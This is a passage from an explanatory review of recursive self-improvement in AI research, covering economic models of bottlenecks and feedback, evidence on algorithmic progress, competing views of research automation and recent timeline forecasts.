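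Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals. Outside reviewers already see a little more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its reviewers had access to Anthropic's survey questions, five passages missing from the public risk report, and some results of the company's internal monitoring for acceleration. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

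## Theory and forecasts of AI that builds its successor

Agents can now do many of the separate jobs involved in making a model. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train more capable successors, which then do the same. This requires AI systems to combine the separate jobs into a complete process. For progress to keep accelerating, each new system must also speed up work on the next one enough. Economists have modelled the conditions under which this would happen, and forecasters have estimated dates for it.

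### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of the work on a new model ten times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the first part and 20 for the second, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the 20 days would remain, so by Amdahl's law the gain could not exceed 5 times.

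The limit on the speed-up rises quickly as AI takes over more of the work. It is 20 times when people still do 5 per cent of the work, and 100 times when they do 1 per cent. Most of the possible speed-up therefore depends on automating the last few tasks, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. A company can partly get around this by doing more of what has become cheap. For example, it can run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this in a model where AI can do a share α of research tasks. However much work the AI does on those tasks, research speeds up by at most

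(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, the formula gives Amdahl's limit of 5 times for α = 0.8. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 62 times. The bottleneck can therefore be severe or fairly mild depending on σ, which is hard to measure.

AI may also help most where there is little left to gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency and can therefore become at most twice as fast. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then slows because the parts that AI does not improve come to dominate the total.

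### Whether more researchers can replace processors

AI could supply a huge amount of research labour, but testing the resulting ideas takes computing power. Suppose a company has ten times as much labour as before and the same computing power for experiments. At one extreme, careful thought can fully replace experiments. If labour and computing contributed equally at the start, research output rises to (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times its old level. At the other extreme, every idea needs its own training run. If the company had just enough processors for its old staff, it cannot test the extra ideas as they arrive, and output does not rise.

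Economists describe positions between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. With a fixed amount of computing, extra labour can keep raising output if the elasticity is above 1, but output has a ceiling if it is below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that when the elasticity is below 1, better software can cause runaway progress only if progress would also run away with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

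Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from wages, staff numbers and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power in the ordinary way, they got 2.58, well above 1. When they instead measured it by the number of nearly full-size experiments it could run, since a company with bigger models may need bigger tests, they got −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the extreme at which extra labour alone achieves nothing.

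The data are too poor to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and none includes a direct figure for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always one third of the computing used for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on how companies changed that number as prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when experiments took about 90 per cent of its research and development computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. AI companies could get a better answer by randomly varying the labour and computing that teams receive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

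### The feedback condition

In the 1960s the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether such an explosion would follow depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of efficiency (half as much computing for the same result) takes twice as much research as the one before. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling also triples the amount of research that AI can do in a month, the second takes 8 months and the third about 5. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into three years, so some limit that the example leaves out would have to end the process. If each doubling raises monthly research output by only 50%, the second takes 16 months and the third about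 21, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for progress to keep accelerating, with computing power and human labour fixed, as

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The term e is the proportional rise in research effort when the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, goes up by one point. The term c is the number of points the index gains when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

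Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues put c at about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if e is more than 1/6.5, which means each new point on the index must add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If research output rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point added about 9 per cent, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high, and conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to bring the product above 1.

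That conclusion could easily be wrong. The 9 per cent gain per point is an average, and they believe the gain has been increasing. If the first ten points made research 1.5 times as productive, for instance, each of the last six added nearly 18 per cent. The value of r is also uncertain. The estimates they list for large models range from a 2.5-fold to a tenfold gain in efficiency per year. If the gain was tenfold while research effort tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which the observed 9 per cent would exceed.

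Tadepalli divides the condition into two parts, capability and efficiency. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, as they can in the usual economic models. That would imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets it do more of each task with the same processors. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do delay the rest, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same processors over more tasks.

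Progress accelerates only if the return to research is above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the simulations. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so acceleration is probably less likely if that computing is a bottleneck. The result also depends mostly on the speed of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

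In this model, progress can accelerate without full automation, because AI's share of the tasks approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. A company with better AI models also earns more and can buy more processors, so its progress may accelerate even if better software alone would not be enough.

### Innovations that need large models

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues assumes that one efficiency figure applies to models of every size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the same assumption in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing known improvements from small models and measuring how much more computing the models then needed. The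 improvements they tested together accounted for a factor of less than 10, and others from published papers for a further factor of less than 10, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Much of the missing gain appears only as models grow. The LSTM, the standard language network before the Transformer, reads text one token at a time. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, this trend makes even an early Transformer, with a poor balance between model size and training text, about 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A second innovation improved that balance. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use extra computing mostly for larger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast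 as model size. This change increased efficiency by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

Together the two innovations account for 88 per cent of the total gain of about 3,360-fold, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Ho and colleagues had looked for effects of this kind in the published results of real models and judged them negligible. Controlled experiments are better at separating an innovation's effect from that of growing budgets, but they can't confirm what happens at sizes nobody trained.

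If Gundlach and colleagues are right, agents that rely on small proxy runs will miss some of the best ideas. Suppose a design's efficiency relative to a baseline doubles with every hundredfold increase in computing. If it only matches the baseline at 10¹⁷ operations, about the size of ASI-Arch's first proxy runs, it will be eight times as efficient as the baseline at 10²³, but a search that keeps only the winners of small tests may well discard it.

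The usual reply is that researchers can train a design at several small sizes and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to the losses, as ArchSpace does, instead of judging the design by one small run. A design that starts behind but improves faster with size then has a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's steeper curve this way. Whitfill and Wu note that if experiments a thousandth of full size are good enough, the same processors can run a thousand times as many. But this is a one-time gain, so it does not change the conditions for runaway progress unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

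Scaling laws can also mislead. The 2020 advice to favour larger models came from a scaling law, and it was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small. Developers still need some large runs to check these laws, and those runs take up scarce processors.

Scale dependence also makes past progress a poor guide to a future in which computing power stops growing. If a company keeps using the same type of Transformer but buys more processors each year, the Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises without any new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possible objection that researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones, and that with fixed computing power they might look for and find a different kind.

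### Incremental work and research judgement

Anthropic argues that AI can advance a long way without brilliant ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, find out what breaks, fix it and try again. AI agents are already good at this kind of work. Even if people still choose the direction, each can steer far more work than before.

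Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, makes the same case in more detail. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the company's essay. One of his examples is CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Another is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Many jobs in AI research, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is less clear how much of the research it can automate.

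The results of Gundlach and colleagues are a problem for this argument, because major ideas may be rare and still account for most of the gains. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer makes up 72 per cent of the efficiency gain they could explain, again in logarithms, and an agent that only refined LSTMs would have missed it. But the better balance between model size and amount of training text came from the kind of systematic experiments that agents might run. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and better data, on which companies now spend heavily.

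People who think research judgement limits progress can accept nearly everything Anthropic reports about engineering. When agents make experiments easy to write, choosing among them becomes more important. If agents propose a thousand experiments and a company has processors for fifty, its progress depends on which fifty it runs. The InnovationEval results and Anthropic's assessment of Claude's judgement fit this view.

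Anthropic replies that judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. In May 2026, Clark thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. AI has since solved much harder mathematics problems than the ones he cited, but he had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. A mathematician can check a proof once it is written, whereas a research direction may take months of expensive experiments to judge. If judgement does not improve with more data and computing, Anthropic expects progress to require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer.

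### Many systems instead of one

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the researcher Eric Drexler describes a large collection of specialised tools, many of them AI systems, that make research easier and improve through the same research. He rejects the picture of a single AI that rewrites itself. An early example of such a tool is Theano, a program that automated the calculus needed to train neural networks, which researchers had previously worked out by hand for each type of model. Once software did this, many more people could try new designs, and some of their work led to better tools.

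In this view, no tool has to be good at everything. Coordinating the tools is one more task, and a language model can do much of it because it understands requests, writes code and can judge results. Removing one bottleneck helps a little, but removing all of them would transform the field. Drexler expects research tasks to be fully automated eventually and treats only the timing as uncertain.

The picture of a network of tools describes current practice better than the older picture of a single model. AlphaEvolve, for example, is a collection of separate parts, and people choose its targets. But the structure of the system doesn't determine how fast it improves. A network of tools is subject to the same feedback condition as a single model, and one missing skill can hold up the whole network. The structure matters more for control, because people can inspect and replace separate tools. This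 becomes harder if a single orchestrator directs all of them and nobody reviews its decisions.

### Forecasts and the events they predict

The soonest date in recent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) about a much broader milestone than Clark's, which is an AI that could build its own successor.

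| Source | Forecast made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | 4 May 2026 | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
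| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Clark forecasts a system that is able to build its successor, whether or not a company uses it to do so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his forecast as a model "fully training its successor", which is stricter. Clark expects a demonstration within a year or two, with a smaller model because leading models cost much more and take many people to build. He also gave a 30 per cent chance for 2027. According to ForkLog, he told readers that if it has not happened by the end of 2028,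 the current technology probably has some deficiency that only human invention can fix.

Different definitions don't explain the largest gap between the forecasts. The second event in the table is harder than the survey's, because it requires AI to beat top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a substantial chance of happening before 2028, while the median expert expects the easier event in 2050. The survey's event also requires AI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, but that can hardly explain a difference of two decades. The median expert gave the survey's event an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2039.

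The survey is also half a year older, and one of its short-term forecasts soon looked cautious. The median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The forecast for 2027 rests mainly on one estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's September report, which found no sustained doubling due to AI. The effect is still large. If AI could speed up only half of the work, it would have to make that half nearly six times as fast to produce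 a 1.7-fold speed-up overall.

In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up of that size less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Simple extrapolations of various trends now put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more detailed model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues have not been able to explain confidently why their model was wrong before, which is a reason to doubt its new dates too.

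The group has changed its dates several times this year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported almost no change, and the sharp revision came three months later. Other forecasters were also cautious about acceleration. In a small survey by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which counts both processors and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters put the chance at 8 per cent.

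### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. According to the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), they often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how automation proceeds.

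In the first scenario, AI does a growing share of research, each gain brings the next one sooner, and bottlenecks are resolved as they appear. In the second, AI also does a growing share of the work, but the gains are too small to sustain the process, and AI's abilities level off. In the third, AI never learns to do some tasks, and these limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. In the fourth, which the report calls the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

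All four can look alike in the early stages. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, which someone who expects an explosion can treat as the first stage of full automation. Someone who expects a plateau can answer that code is unusually easy to specify and test, so AI will soon reach tasks that are harder to specify and test. Failures can also be read in different ways. When the workshop met, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Some participants could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and others as a fault in the software around the models that developers would soon fix. If no major bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or AI may not have reached it yet.

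Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought an AI able to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected each new field to need its own data and slow real-world experiments. Two people could therefore agree on when AI will automate AI research and still disagree by years about when it will transform medicine or manufacturing.

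Toner and colleagues suggest several measurements that could help separate these views. One is whether researchers at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of work as agents take over the old ones, which would support the expanding pie view. Another is how long AI takes to progress from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting a research strategy. The time between the earlier stages may help predict when AI will reach the last one. However, direct evidence about the final stages may not appear until shortly before full automation.
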